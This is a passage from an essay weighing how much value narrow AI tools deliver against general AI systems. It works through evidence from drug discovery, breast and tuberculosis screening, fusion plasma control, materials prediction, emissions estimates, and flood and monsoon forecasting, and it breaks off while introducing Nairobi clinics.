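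Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill owned by the Japanese company Takeda, has gone further. In two phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against 11% to 13% on placebo. Takeda also tested it against deucravacitinib, an approved pill that blocks the same enzyme. Campbell (2026), in *EADV 2026*, reports that skin cleared completely in 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib and 13.9% on deucravacitinib. Serious adverse events occurred in 3% of patients on zasocitinib, against less than 1% on placebo and 1.5% on apremilast, another psoriasis pill, according to AJMC (2026). The FDA should decide by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

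People disagree about whether AI discovered the molecule. Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry* credits an AI-driven design process. Nimbus Therapeutics, which found the molecule, used physics simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. According to AIAIAI.FYI, Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, told PharmaVoice that he would not describe a compound from 2020 as the first AI-approved drug.

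A narrow-only policy would allow both physics simulations and models that score compounds, since both are specialized tools, so the label matters little for such a policy. It is harder to judge how much the tools contributed, because nobody knows how good a drug the same chemists would have found without them. The enzyme was already a known target, so the software improved the molecule but did not supply the idea of targeting it.

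Other candidates have failed. Verge Genomics used AI to identify VRG50635 as a treatment for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control muscles, but the drug never got beyond an early trial. According to the website *Number of Diseases Cured by AI*, 117 AI-discovered candidates from 63 companies had entered human trials by July 2025, but neither the FDA nor its European counterpart had approved any AI-discovered drug by late November 2026. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that grew out of the AlphaFold work, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 but had not yet given any of its drugs to a patient.

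The count of zero is weak evidence against the tools, because most of these companies' candidates are only a few years old and few drugs of any kind get through every phase that quickly. But it does show how little of the promised medical value has arrived, so any figure for V_N in drug discovery is still a forecast.

### Screening and diagnosis

Specialized AI is already used in medical imaging. The same website counts 1,614 FDA-authorized AI devices, mostly for radiology. There is little evidence that many of them benefit patients, which makes the Swedish MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial particularly valuable.

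Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women attending routine breast screening to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, a program called Transpara first scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. These radiologists could see the spots the program had marked as suspicious.

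Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Digital Health*, reported 338 cancers found with AI (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 without it (5.0 per 1,000), an increase of 29%. Radiologists made 44% fewer readings with AI, 61,248 instead of 109,692. False alarms barely increased, from 1.4% of women to 1.5%.

Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, so finding more cancers is not necessarily good. Researchers also count interval cancers, which are found between screenings, often because a woman notices a lump. If the extra cancers found at screening are dangerous, there should be fewer interval cancers later. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Lancet*, counted 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group over two years, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This showed that AI-supported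 screening was not meaningfully worse by the trial's standard, which allowed up to 20% more interval cancers, but did not show that it was better.

Screening with AI also caught a larger share of all cancers, 80.5% against 73.8% without it. There were fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types, 43 against 59, though the trial was not designed to test that difference. Nobody has yet measured an effect on deaths.

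Breast screening provides some of the best evidence about narrow AI. The saving in radiologists' time is large and hardly in doubt, and all of it would remain under a strict law limiting AI to narrow tools. It is unclear how much a more general system could add. It might take a woman's medical history into account or explain the result to her, but it would be limited by what an X-ray can show, just as a narrow tool is.

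Diagnosis is often more open-ended than screening. A mammogram program answers one question about one kind of image, while a patient with a fever and a rash could have any of hundreds of conditions, and the doctor has to decide what to ask next. General-purpose models have an advantage here. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *JAMA Network Open*, randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through written cases with or without GPT-4. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

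The cases were tidy written summaries and the model is now old, so the size of the gap means little for current practice. But the result matters for the choice between policies, because only the looser one would let a model like GPT-4 advise a doctor. The same is true of tools for poor countries, where both policies would allow tuberculosis X-ray readers but only the looser one would allow the AI adviser in Kenyan clinics. The trial also casts doubt on the premise that people with tools can do the rest, since the doctors had access to a model that diagnosed better than they did and got almost no benefit from it.

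### Whether general agents would escape the same limits

Amodei predicts that powerful AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He expects this progress to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminate most cancer and double the human lifespan. Hill and Stein are more cautious. They call clinical trials "a formidable bottleneck" and write that even vast improvements from AI along the way do not guarantee massive health gains in the short to medium run.

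Suppose a drug takes 13 years to develop, with five spent finding a target and a molecule and eight on trials and review. If narrow tools cut the first part to three years, the total falls to 11. If general agents cut it to one year, the total falls to nine. Narrow tools would then save half as much time as agents, and most of the 13-year wait would remain even with agents.

Testing rentosertib is taking much longer than designing it did. Insilico needed about 18 months to get from target to candidate. The phase 2a trial started in June 2023, and the trial registry lists October 2029, more than six years later, as the expected date for the main phase 3 results. An agent that designed the molecule in an afternoon would have saved a year and a half at most.

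Amodei responds that much of the slowness of trials comes from the need to evaluate drugs that barely work. Statistics partly supports this, because the number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect. If changes in lung capacity vary between patients with a standard deviation of 180 mL, a trial needs about 144 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of 60 mL. It needs about 36 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a benefit of 120 mL, and recruiting them takes much less time.

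Detecting rare side effects takes a large number of patients, however well the drug works. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a reaction that affects 1 person in 1,000, researchers must give the drug to about 3,000 people. Takeda's application for zasocitinib is based on results from nearly 3,000 patients. Regulators may accept less certainty for a serious illness with no other treatment, but probably not for a skin condition or a pill that healthy people would take for decades to slow aging.

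Much of the delay also has non-biological causes. Patients in the rentosertib trial took the drug for 12 weeks, but the trial lasted about 14 months, largely because 22 hospitals needed nine months to enroll 71 people. Another two years passed between its end and the first dose in phase 3. More money, more sites and faster decisions could shorten these delays.

Amodei notes that Covid vaccines won approval in nine months, and he thinks his forecast could hold if each drug took a year and many were developed at once. But governments and companies achieved the vaccine timeline without AGI. To the extent that trials are slow because of how they are organized, a country with only narrow tools could speed them up too, and the shorter trials would count toward both V_N and V_G.

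The remaining obstacle is the biology, and many candidates fail in phase 2. Most of the difference between narrow and general AI in medicine probably depends on whether a general system could choose better targets. Going by the table above, if a general system raised phase 2 success from 30% to 60%, the same number of candidates would yield twice as many drugs. Amodei argues that a shortage of talented people holds back discoveries, which suggests that a general system could choose better targets. But a brilliant biologist with the same incomplete data about a protein may still have to run slow experiments to find out what it does.

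In early 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company with an automated laboratory, described an experiment in which GPT-5 chose the ingredients for making a protein outside living cells. Robots mixed them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 different mixtures, the cost of making the protein was about 40% lower than the best previous result.

The general model chose the experiments, but the task had a clear numerical score and results came back quickly, with no wait for cells to grow. Aguirre's argument implies that a specialized optimizer should also be able to do this, but the experiment didn't include one for comparison. Developers are selling models for more open-ended biology, including GPT-Rosalind, but a better mixture of reagents is little evidence of whether those models can find the cause of a disease.

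Ghareeb and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, came closer to that. Robin is a set of AI agents, built on general language models, from the research organization FutureHouse. Given dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, the agents read the literature and proposed that making certain cells in the retina better at clearing away debris might help. They suggested drugs to test, analyzed the results, and then proposed ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. It worked in cells in a dish. A trial would be needed to show whether it helps patients, since many drugs that work in a dish fail in people.

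Neither these systems nor narrow ones have yet been shown to raise the success rate in phase 2. If general models prove better at choosing targets, the looser policy might keep much of that advantage. People carried out Robin's experiments, and a chatbot that only answers questions could do much of the reading and proposing for a biologist willing to ask one question at a time.

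## Energy, fusion, climate and new materials

New energy sources need factories, power lines and permits before they can be used, just as new drugs need trials. Aguirre counts fusion and other new energy among the few benefits of AI he accepts as strongly good, so his argument depends on narrow tools doing well here. Much of the AI that energy companies use today forecasts demand, detects faults or adjusts machinery, and even a strict narrow-only law would allow it.

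### How much existing tools could cut emissions

In its April 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes energy statistics and forecasts, considered a scenario in which companies and households have widely adopted existing AI applications by 2035. The report's chapter *AI and climate change* estimates that these applications would cut carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions by 1,400 million tonnes that year. That is about 4% of the world's 2024 emissions from burning fuel. The report compares the cut with energy-related emissions in 2035 and puts it at around 5%, as quoted in Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025).

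The applications are ordinary. A program that adjusts heating and ventilation can save around 10% of a building's energy. Better routes and smoother driving make vehicles 5–10% more efficient, and a better mix of fuels improves the energy efficiency of cement production by more than 2%. The IEA also describes programs that find methane leaks in satellite data and keep gas-fired power plants close to their best operating conditions, but the 1,400 million tonnes doesn't include their savings. It covers only the sectors that use energy, such as industry, transport and buildings, and leaves out any breakthrough that AI might bring.

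In *Green and intelligent*, Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) reached a much higher figure from a different set of sectors. They counted all greenhouse gases, converted into the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming.

| | IEA | Stern and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in 2035 | 1.4 billion tonnes | 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes |
| Sectors | industry, transport, buildings | power, meat and dairy, light road vehicles |
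| New discoveries | left out | included (proteins, battery compositions) |
| Adoption | wide use of existing applications | estimated from ratings of price, appeal and access |
| AI's own emissions | compared, not subtracted | compared, not subtracted |

The power sector accounts for 1.8 billion tonnes of the higher estimate. Stern and colleagues assume that better forecasts and grid management could raise the output of solar and wind farms by up to 20%. This seems optimistic, because the extra electricity would have to come from better-run turbines and from power that farms now discard when the grid cannot take it. In most countries, that discarded power is a small part of their output.

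Meat and dairy contribute between 0.9 and 3.0 billion tonnes, more than half of the total at the top of the range. Stern and colleagues expect plant-based and other alternatives to win 8–14% of the market by 2035 without AI. If AI helps find proteins with a better taste and texture, they expect 18–33%, and if it also brings costs down to those of ordinary meat and milk, 27–50%. They rated each product's affordability, attractiveness and accessibility on a five-color scale from dark red to dark green, then used the growth of earlier technologies to turn the ratings into market shares. The calculation is systematic, but it depends on a judgment about how much AI would improve each rating. Their example of a tool that could speed up the search for proteins is AlphaFold, but its predictions had not led to a visible increase in early drug research after three years, and there is no obvious reason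 to expect faster results in alternative proteins.

Cars supply the remaining 0.5 to 0.6 billion tonnes, mostly because people share vehicles more efficiently.

Nearly all the uses of AI in the two estimates are narrow. Grid forecasts, route planning and protein prediction all have clear numerical scores, as Aguirre's argument requires. The main exception is the AI assistant that Stern and colleagues imagine persuading people to make greener choices. It might be a chatbot, which would be legal only under the looser policy.

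These estimates are scenarios, and the IEA warns that the actual effect could be marginal because "there is currently no momentum" to ensure wide adoption. The IEA surveyed energy companies for a 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, and found that the largest barrier was a lack of digital skills. General AI might help with this, since a factory with no software engineers could ask an agent to connect its boilers to an optimizer, or ask a chatbot to explain how. But much equipment has no sensors or digital connection, and open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption, so somebody would still need to install the sensors and release the data.

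### AI's own demand for electricity

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, projects that data centers will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, double the current level. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports that their emissions will rise more slowly than their electricity use, though natural gas will supply around 60% of the electricity for US data centers and coal nearly half for AI data centers in China. The projection comes from the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario. According to Evans (2026), in *IEA*, that scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force, but does not assume that governments will keep every pledge.

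Data centers emitted around 180 million tonnes in 2024, so a 70% rise would take them to roughly 300 million. In its 2026 update, the IEA expects about 350 million in 2035, a quarter of the 1,400 million tonnes that existing applications could save that year. Stern and colleagues give a higher range of 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes, but even their highest figure is half their lowest estimate of the savings.

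Comparing the totals in this way can mislead because the emissions are already happening, while most of the savings depend on adoption that may never happen. The comparison also leaves out what people do with the time and money that AI saves them. The IEA estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035. Well-documented AI applications could save about 3% of final energy consumption by then, so growth might use up between a third and all of that saving.

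The savings and the electricity use also come largely from different systems. A program that controls a building's heating needs little computing. The IEA traces much of the uncertainty about future demand to video generation, reasoning and agents, which can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text. It expects AI-focused data centers to triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030. No published figure divides that growth between narrow and general systems, but general models probably account for most of it.

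Narrow tools could deliver more than 100% of AI's value on emissions if general AI's data centers emit more than it saves. Suppose narrow tools cut emissions by a net 1,400 million tonnes, and adding general AI saves another 100 million tonnes but its new data centers emit 200 million. The total cut would fall to 1,300 million tonnes, and the narrow share would be 108%. A general system that found a much cheaper way to make clean power would reverse this, so the narrow share depends on how likely such a discovery is and how soon anyone could build the technology.

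Construction is already the slow part of expanding the power system. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects waiting for a grid connection, including wind and solar farms, batteries and data centers. Stenlund's *Ny prognos* (2026) reports that in Texas, Virginia, Finland and the United Kingdom, the data centers waiting to connect would together need more power than the whole area now uses at its peak. The world needs about 26 million kilometers of new power lines by 2035, and copper, cables and transformers are already scarce.

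Narrow software can get more out of the existing grid. Some programs use the weather to estimate how much current a line can carry before it overheats, which is often more than the fixed limit operators assume. The IEA estimates that existing AI applications could free 175 gigawatts of transmission capacity. It also thinks better grid technology and more flexible rules could together connect up to 1,600 gigawatts of the projects waiting to join the grid, though regulators would have to approve many of the rule changes. A general agent could write connection studies and permit applications faster than engineers do, which would help where paperwork causes the delay. But if every developer had one, the queue might get longer. Making more transformers would still require more factories.

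### How a learned controller holds a plasma

Fusion would add a new source of clean power, and it is also a good test of what a narrow system can do. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that heats hydrogen to more than 100 million degrees Celsius, until it becomes a plasma, a gas of charged particles, and some of the nuclei fuse. Magnetic fields keep the plasma off the walls. When it is in balance, the magnetic force matches the outward push of its pressure:

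J × B = ∇p

Here J is the density of electric current in the plasma, B is the magnetic field, and ∇p is the rate at which pressure changes from place to place. Operators adjust the field by changing the currents in coils around the ring. A tall, narrow plasma performs better than a round one but tends to slide up or down, so the coils must correct its position within thousandths of a second.

Engineers usually write separate programs to control the position, current and shape of the plasma in a tokamak, and have to redesign some of them for each new shape. In 2022 Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center replaced these programs with one neural network on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. Degrave, Felici and colleagues described the work in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*.

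Ten thousand times a second, the network receives readings from 34 wire loops that measure magnetic flux, 38 probes that measure the local field, and sensors on the 19 control coils, then sets a voltage for each coil. The voltages change the currents in the coils, which changes the field and moves the plasma, producing the next set of readings.

The network learned this in a simulator, because a real tokamak allows far too few attempts. The simulator used the balance equation to calculate how the plasma would respond to each set of voltages. A reward function scored the result by how close the plasma came to the target shape, position and current, with a penalty for losing control. Over many simulated runs, training adjusted the network to raise its score. The researchers varied uncertain properties of the plasma between runs so that the network would not depend on one guess about them. They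 also penalized it for entering conditions where they knew the simulator was unreliable.

The network then controlled the real machine without further training. It produced several plasma shapes, including two separate plasmas in the chamber at once. But TCV's plasmas last only a few seconds, conventional programs could already hold most of these shapes, and the experiment didn't aim to produce fusion power. The main gain was that researchers could specify a new shape by changing the reward instead of designing a new controller.

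In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (2024), Seo and colleagues used two neural networks to avoid tearing instabilities in DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. In a tearing instability, magnetic field lines break and reconnect in a different pattern, which lets heat leak out and can make the whole plasma collapse. No simulator could predict this quickly and accurately enough, so the researchers trained the first network on records of earlier DIII-D experiments to estimate the risk of tearing up to 300 milliseconds ahead. The second network changed the heating power and the plasma's shape, and was trained to keep the pressure high for as long as the predicted risk stayed below a limit. In experiments, it avoided the instability under conditions in which a comparison run became unstable.

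Both systems are about as narrow as AI gets, and the second depends on records from a single machine. A new tokamak has no such records. In October 2025, Google DeepMind and Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a Massachusetts company, announced a partnership to try to solve this problem. They use TORAX, a fast plasma simulator that DeepMind developed, to prepare for SPARC, the company's first tokamak. They want to find settings that produce the most fusion power within safe limits and to train controllers that spread the escaping heat over the wall. SPARC was still under construction at the time, so they had only simulated runs to show. They can't test whether the controllers work as well as the one in Lausanne did until SPARC is running.

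### Obstacles to fusion that are not control problems

A power plant has to produce much more energy than it consumes. In 1997 JET, a European tokamak in England, produced 16 megawatts of fusion power while its heating systems put 24 megawatts into the plasma. Better control helps raise the ratio of fusion power to heating power, but so do stronger magnets and larger machines, which companies have to manufacture.

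Fuel is another difficulty. Most designs fuse deuterium, which is plentiful in seawater, with tritium, a form of hydrogen that decays with a half-life of about 12 years. Producing one gigawatt of fusion power for a year consumes about 56 kilograms of tritium. Common estimates put the world's civilian stock at roughly 25 to 30 kilograms. Each plant will therefore have to make its own by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium when neutrons hit it. No tokamak has yet run on tritium it made itself.

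The same neutrons carry 80% of the energy released, and they knock atoms out of place in whatever they hit. A wall that becomes brittle after two years could make a working reactor uneconomical. Engineers can calculate some of this damage, but to be confident about a steel they have to expose samples to neutrons of the right energy, and few facilities can produce enough of them.

The evidence on plasma control supports Aguirre's view that human physicists can do what narrow tools don't, since physicists chose the goals and a narrow network found the voltages. A general agent might be more useful for designing the lithium blanket or choosing candidate steels, where there is no single score and the work crosses several fields. Progress would still have to wait for the neutron tests. Licensing can move faster without AI. In 2023 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission chose to regulate fusion plants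 under lighter rules than those for fission reactors.

### From predicted crystals to useful materials

Better steels, magnets and batteries depend on materials science, where researchers have used AI to propose very large numbers of new materials. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), Merchant and colleagues at Google described GNoME, a neural network that predicts a crystal's energy from the arrangement of its atoms. They generated candidates, largely by swapping elements in known crystals, and used the network to discard the unpromising ones. They checked the rest with a slower calculation from quantum physics, added the results to the training data, and repeated the process.

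The important quantity is how a crystal's energy compares with that of its rivals:

energy above the hull = energy of the crystal − energy of the best mixture of other compounds with the same elements

If the result is positive, the crystal could release energy by breaking up into the mixture, so it is not fully stable. GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were more stable than every previously known alternative. Many of these were less stable than other new structures, which left 381,000 on the updated list of stable crystals. Stern and colleagues mention more than 2 million structures, "over 45 times the number identified to date by science", but they use the count from before the new structures were compared with one another. The 381,000 are about eight times the 48,000 previously known stable crystals.

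Other laboratories had already independently made 736 of the structures GNoME predicted. This is good evidence that the predictions are often right, but the laboratories did not need GNoME to make those materials.

Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, went through the list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024). They found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. More than 18,000 of the predicted compounds contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, which makes practical use very unlikely. Others were small variations on familiar compounds. They suggested calling the predictions "compounds" and keeping the word "material" for substances with a demonstrated use.

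A stable crystal can also be hard to make. The calculation assumes absolute zero and gives no recipe. The A-Lab, a robotic facility at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, tried to automate the search for recipes. Software trained on published papers proposed ingredients and temperatures, robots mixed and heated the powders, and another program identified the product from its X-ray pattern. If a recipe failed, the system tried another. Szymanski and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023) that the lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

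In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman and colleagues rechecked the A-Lab's products and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. In some cases the automated X-ray analysis was poor. The predictions also ignored disorder. They gave each element its own set of positions in the crystal, but in a real crystal two similar elements often share positions at random. A disordered crystal can have the predicted chemical formula and still be an alloy that chemists have known for decades. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab, agreed that a person could analyze the X-ray data better, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do.

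A general system with broad knowledge of chemistry might have caught the mistakes by suspecting, as an experienced chemist would, that a supposedly new compound was a known alloy. The looser policy would permit such a system because it could raise the objection without acting on its own. Leeman and colleagues asked for something narrower, namely reliable software for analyzing X-ray patterns and predictions that take disorder into account. Either approach would help establish what the robots had made, but not whether anyone could use it.

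### The evidence that MIT disowned

For a few months, one paper seemed to show that AI could take new materials from discovery to products. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at MIT, described a large American company that gave 1,018 scientists a tool for proposing new materials. Teams had supposedly received it at random times. The paper reported that the tool led to 44% more materials discovered, 39% more patent filings and 17% more product innovation. It also reported that the best scientists nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little.

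Those results would have been close to ideal evidence in favor of narrow AI, because the tool was specialized, people did the rest of the work, and the effects reached products. Acemoglu and David Autor, prominent MIT economists, praised the paper, and journalists and researchers widely cited it as proof of large gains.

In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the source or reliability of the data, or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper's removal from the public archive where it had appeared. Acemoglu and Autor also withdrew their support. MIT cited student privacy and did not explain what had gone wrong, saying only that the author was no longer at the university. The paper should no longer count as evidence for or against the claim that narrow tools speed up materials research. No comparable study has replaced it, so estimates of how much AI speeds up the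 path from a predicted material to a product are much less certain than they seemed in early 2025.

### Materials in use

AI has helped develop a few materials that companies now sell, though usually less than headlines suggest. Strong aluminum alloys tend to crack when manufacturers 3D-print them. Researchers at HRL Laboratories in California realized that coating the metal powder with suitable nanoparticles could prevent this. Software from Citrine Informatics, which applies AI to materials, then helped them search more than 11 million combinations of powders and particles. HRL began selling the resulting alloy in 2019, with a NASA center as its first customer. Aguirre recommends this division of labor, in which people supply the main idea and software searches through the options.

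Such examples are few partly because testing takes a long time. A battery material has to survive hundreds or thousands of charges, and an aircraft alloy has to resist years of stress. Manufacturers also need to make a new material cheaply by the tonne, often in a new factory, before a car or aircraft company will rely on it.

Narrow tools can shorten some battery-life tests. *Data-driven prediction of battery cycle life before capacity degradation* (Severson et al., 2019) describes a model trained on 124 commercial lithium-ion cells that lasted between 150 and 2,300 charges. Using data from a cell's first 100 charges, the model predicted how long the cell would last with an average error of about 9%. A general agent could use the same model, and might be better at working out why a promising cell failed early. But a model trained on one type of battery may fail on a new type, so whether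 a lab used the narrow tool or the agent, someone would first need to build a batch of the new cells and run them until they wore out.

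## Poor countries: flood, weather, crop and health tools

A flood forecast needs no factory or clinical trial, so it can reach people much sooner than a new drug or battery material. Narrow forecasting tools already cover much of the poor world, and in a few cases researchers have measured whether forecasts left people better off. A forecast helps only if people receive it, trust it and have the money to act on it.

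### Floods on rivers without gauges

Hydrologists usually forecast a river's flow with a model fitted to years of measurements from that river, but many rivers in poor countries have no gauge. Google trained one neural network on records from thousands of gauged rivers worldwide, along with data on the weather and the land each river drains. The network can learn from these that rain runs off steep clay faster than off flat sand, for example, and such patterns let it estimate the flow of a river that nobody has measured. A second model then predicts which areas will flood (Hunt 2026, *Ask a Scientist*, Google's blog).

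*Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Dube, Gauch and colleagues, 2024) tested the first model on rivers left out of its training data. Its predictions of extreme floods five days ahead were at least about as reliable as the same-day estimates of the Global Flood Awareness System, the leading existing system. The researchers had records from 5,680 gauges, according to PreventionWeb's *AI could help predict floods where traditional methods struggle*.

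A newer version of Google's flood model is as accurate seven days ahead as the older one was at five, according to the company's *How we’re helping partners with improved and expanded AI-based flood forecasting*. Hunt puts current coverage at 150 countries, in areas where more than 2 billion people live. However, Google lacks the data to validate the model everywhere, according to Google Research's *An improved flood forecasting AI model, trained and evaluated globally*, and it offers the unvalidated forecasts only to researchers and other experts. Those forecasts are for places with few measurements, which often have little other warning.

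Flash floods in cities were harder to predict because hardly any city has sensors that record them. Google used Gemini, its general-purpose model, to extract records of 2.6 million past floods from more than 5 million news reports, then used these records to build a specialized model that gives up to 24 hours' warning. Its forecasts are coarse, covering squares 20 km across, and it cannot predict dam failures, according to Google's *How does the Urban Flash Flood Model Work?*. A strict narrow-only law would permit this model but forbid Gemini, which prepared its data. People could have used simpler text-search software instead, but probably with more work and more mistakes.

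### Cash before the water arrives

A family that believes a flood warning may still be unable to afford a boat, or food while its fields are under water. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* describes how the UN's World Food Programme sent about $53 each by mobile phone to 23,434 households along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh in July 2020, just before a severe flood. According to Poole, households that received the money were 52% less likely to go a day without eating than those that didn't, and 12.5% more likely to evacuate. Three months later, their children were 3.8% more likely to have eaten three meals the day before.

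Some of that benefit must have come from the money itself, regardless of when it arrived. A smaller study comes closer to isolating the effect of timing by comparing 222 households that received early cash with 222 similar ones that received only the usual relief. Anticipation Hub's *Does cash assistance make a difference before floods?* reports that the early payment appears to have helped people evacuate. The researchers balanced the two groups statistically, but this cannot rule out differences they did not measure.

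The forecast behind the 2020 payments came from Bangladesh's national warning system, not from Google. The money reached people 100 days sooner than it had after the 2019 floods, according to Anticipation Hub's *Generating evidence on the impact of WFP’s anticipatory cash transfers*. No flood forecast extends 100 days ahead, so most of that gain must have come from deciding in advance who would pay, how much and to whom. Better AI could add a few days of warning, or extend such schemes to rivers without gauges.

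In Kogi, a flood-prone part of Nigeria, the charity GiveDirectly used Google's forecasts to send cash before the water rose. Hunt reports that incomes more than doubled and food insecurity fell by 90%. These figures are weak evidence of what the forecasts contributed, because they come from Google, Hunt mentions no comparison group, and the effects are much larger than those in Bangladesh.

### When the monsoon will start

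An Indian farmer who plants at the first rain can lose the crop if a dry spell follows, but waiting too long wastes part of the growing season. J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* summarizes a 2022 randomized trial in the state of Telangana, in which the economist Fiona Burlig and colleagues tested whether a forecast helps with this decision. They gave 497 households in 100 villages a forecast of when the monsoon would start, roughly 40 days ahead, and compared them with 495 households in another 100 villages. They offered insurance instead to 248 households in 50 other villages.

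Farmers in the forecast group all heard the same dates, which were bad news for those who had expected early rain and good news for those who had expected it late.

| Forecast compared with the farmer's expectation | Land under cultivation | Farm profit, leaving out flooded farms |
|---|---|---|
| Later rain | 22% less | about $341 lower |
| About the same | no change | no change |
| Earlier rain | 21% more | about $493 higher |

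The profit figures are imprecise, partly because severe floods that year ruined many crops. Food consumption per person was 7% higher across the whole forecast group than in the comparison villages.

A correct forecast lowered some farmers' profits. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, argue that a farmer can reasonably give up some expected profit to avoid a ruinous loss, so one season's profits cannot show whether a forecast was worth having. They prefer to judge a forecast by whether farmers who understood it changed their decisions. The Telangana forecast was useful by that test, though the test doesn't measure how useful it was.

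The Telangana forecast came from the Potsdam Institute, a German climate research center, not from an AI weather model. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry used AI for a much larger program, which texted weekly forecasts of the monsoon's local start to 38 million farmers in 13 states. Aitken and colleagues, who helped design the forecasts, defined the start of the monsoon as at least five wet days with no ten-day dry spell in the following month. Predicting that two weeks ahead requires a rainfall forecast for the next 45 days, which is beyond current AI weather models.

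They therefore combined two AI models, one from Google and one from the European weather center, with 124 years of Indian rainfall records. They used the records to calculate what a farmer could work out without any forecast:

chance of onset next week, given none so far = chance of onset next week ÷ chance of onset after today

In one region, the records alone give a 9% chance that the rains will start in the week after June 26. But the rains start later than June 26 in only about a fifth of years, so if they have not come by then, the chance rises to 42%. Farmers can see for themselves whether the rains have come, so a forecast is useful only if it beats this updated estimate. The AI models alone did not beat it beyond one week, but the combination did. Its error score was about 15% better one week ahead and still slightly better at four weeks.

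The 2025 monsoon reached the mainland eight days early and then stalled for more than two weeks, but the combined forecast was about as accurate as in a normal year. However, in seven of the 28 areas that received messages, the first message went out after the rains had started, according to the program's definition.

Between 31% and 52% of farmers surveyed by telephone in two states said they had adjusted their planting, according to IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*. The surveys had no comparison group, and farmers may have told a government caller what they thought the government wanted to hear. The Telangana trial is better evidence, but its researchers visited each household to explain a forecast, and a text message may have less effect.

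India's weather office launched its own AI-based system in May 2026. Every Wednesday it issues forecasts up to four weeks ahead for 16 states and more than 3,000 sub-districts (Sharma, 2026, *Now, get AI-enabled weather forecast from IMD*). That year the monsoon reached Kerala, in the far south, nine days later than the office had predicted in a separate official forecast (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026, *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’*). By mid-July farmers had sown 16% less than the year before (Shagun, 2026, *These are the 111 districts the government flagged as vulnerable*). Neither figure measures how good the new local forecasts were. About half of India's cultivated land has no irrigation, and there even a perfect forecast can only help a farmer choose a hardier crop or plant at a better time.

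### Tuberculosis X-rays

Screening for tuberculosis also suits a narrow tool. The disease usually affects the lungs, and many places where it is common have an X-ray machine but no radiologist. Programs such as CAD4TB and qXR score each chest X-ray for signs of the disease. Health workers send people who score above a chosen threshold for a laboratory test of their sputum, which costs more and takes longer than an X-ray. Since 2021 the World Health Organization has recommended such programs as an alternative to human readers when screening people aged 15 and over.

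Qin and colleagues (2021), in *The Lancet Digital Health*, compared five of these programs on X-rays from nearly 24,000 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh. All five did better than the local radiologists and could have halved the number of laboratory tests while catching at least 90% of tuberculosis cases. They did worse with older people and with those who had had tuberculosis before, probably because old scars can look like active disease.

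A more accurate reading helps only if the patient then gets treatment. In *PLOS Medicine*, MacPherson and colleagues (2021) reported a trial in Malawi of adults who came to a clinic with a cough. Within 56 days, 15 of the 497 people offered computer-read X-rays and HIV tests had started tuberculosis treatment, compared with 5 of the 473 who received usual care. The median wait for treatment was one day in the first group and 11 days in the second. The numbers are small, and because the trial tested the X-rays, software and HIV tests together, it does not show how much the software added. A clinic with the software would still need electricity, a working X-ray machine, laboratory tests and a supply of drugs.

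### A general model in Nairobi clinics

Most clinic patients do not come with one well-defined question. At Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, staff may see five or six patients an hour, with anything from a rash to heart failure. Most of the staff are clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship, and often have no specialist to ask.

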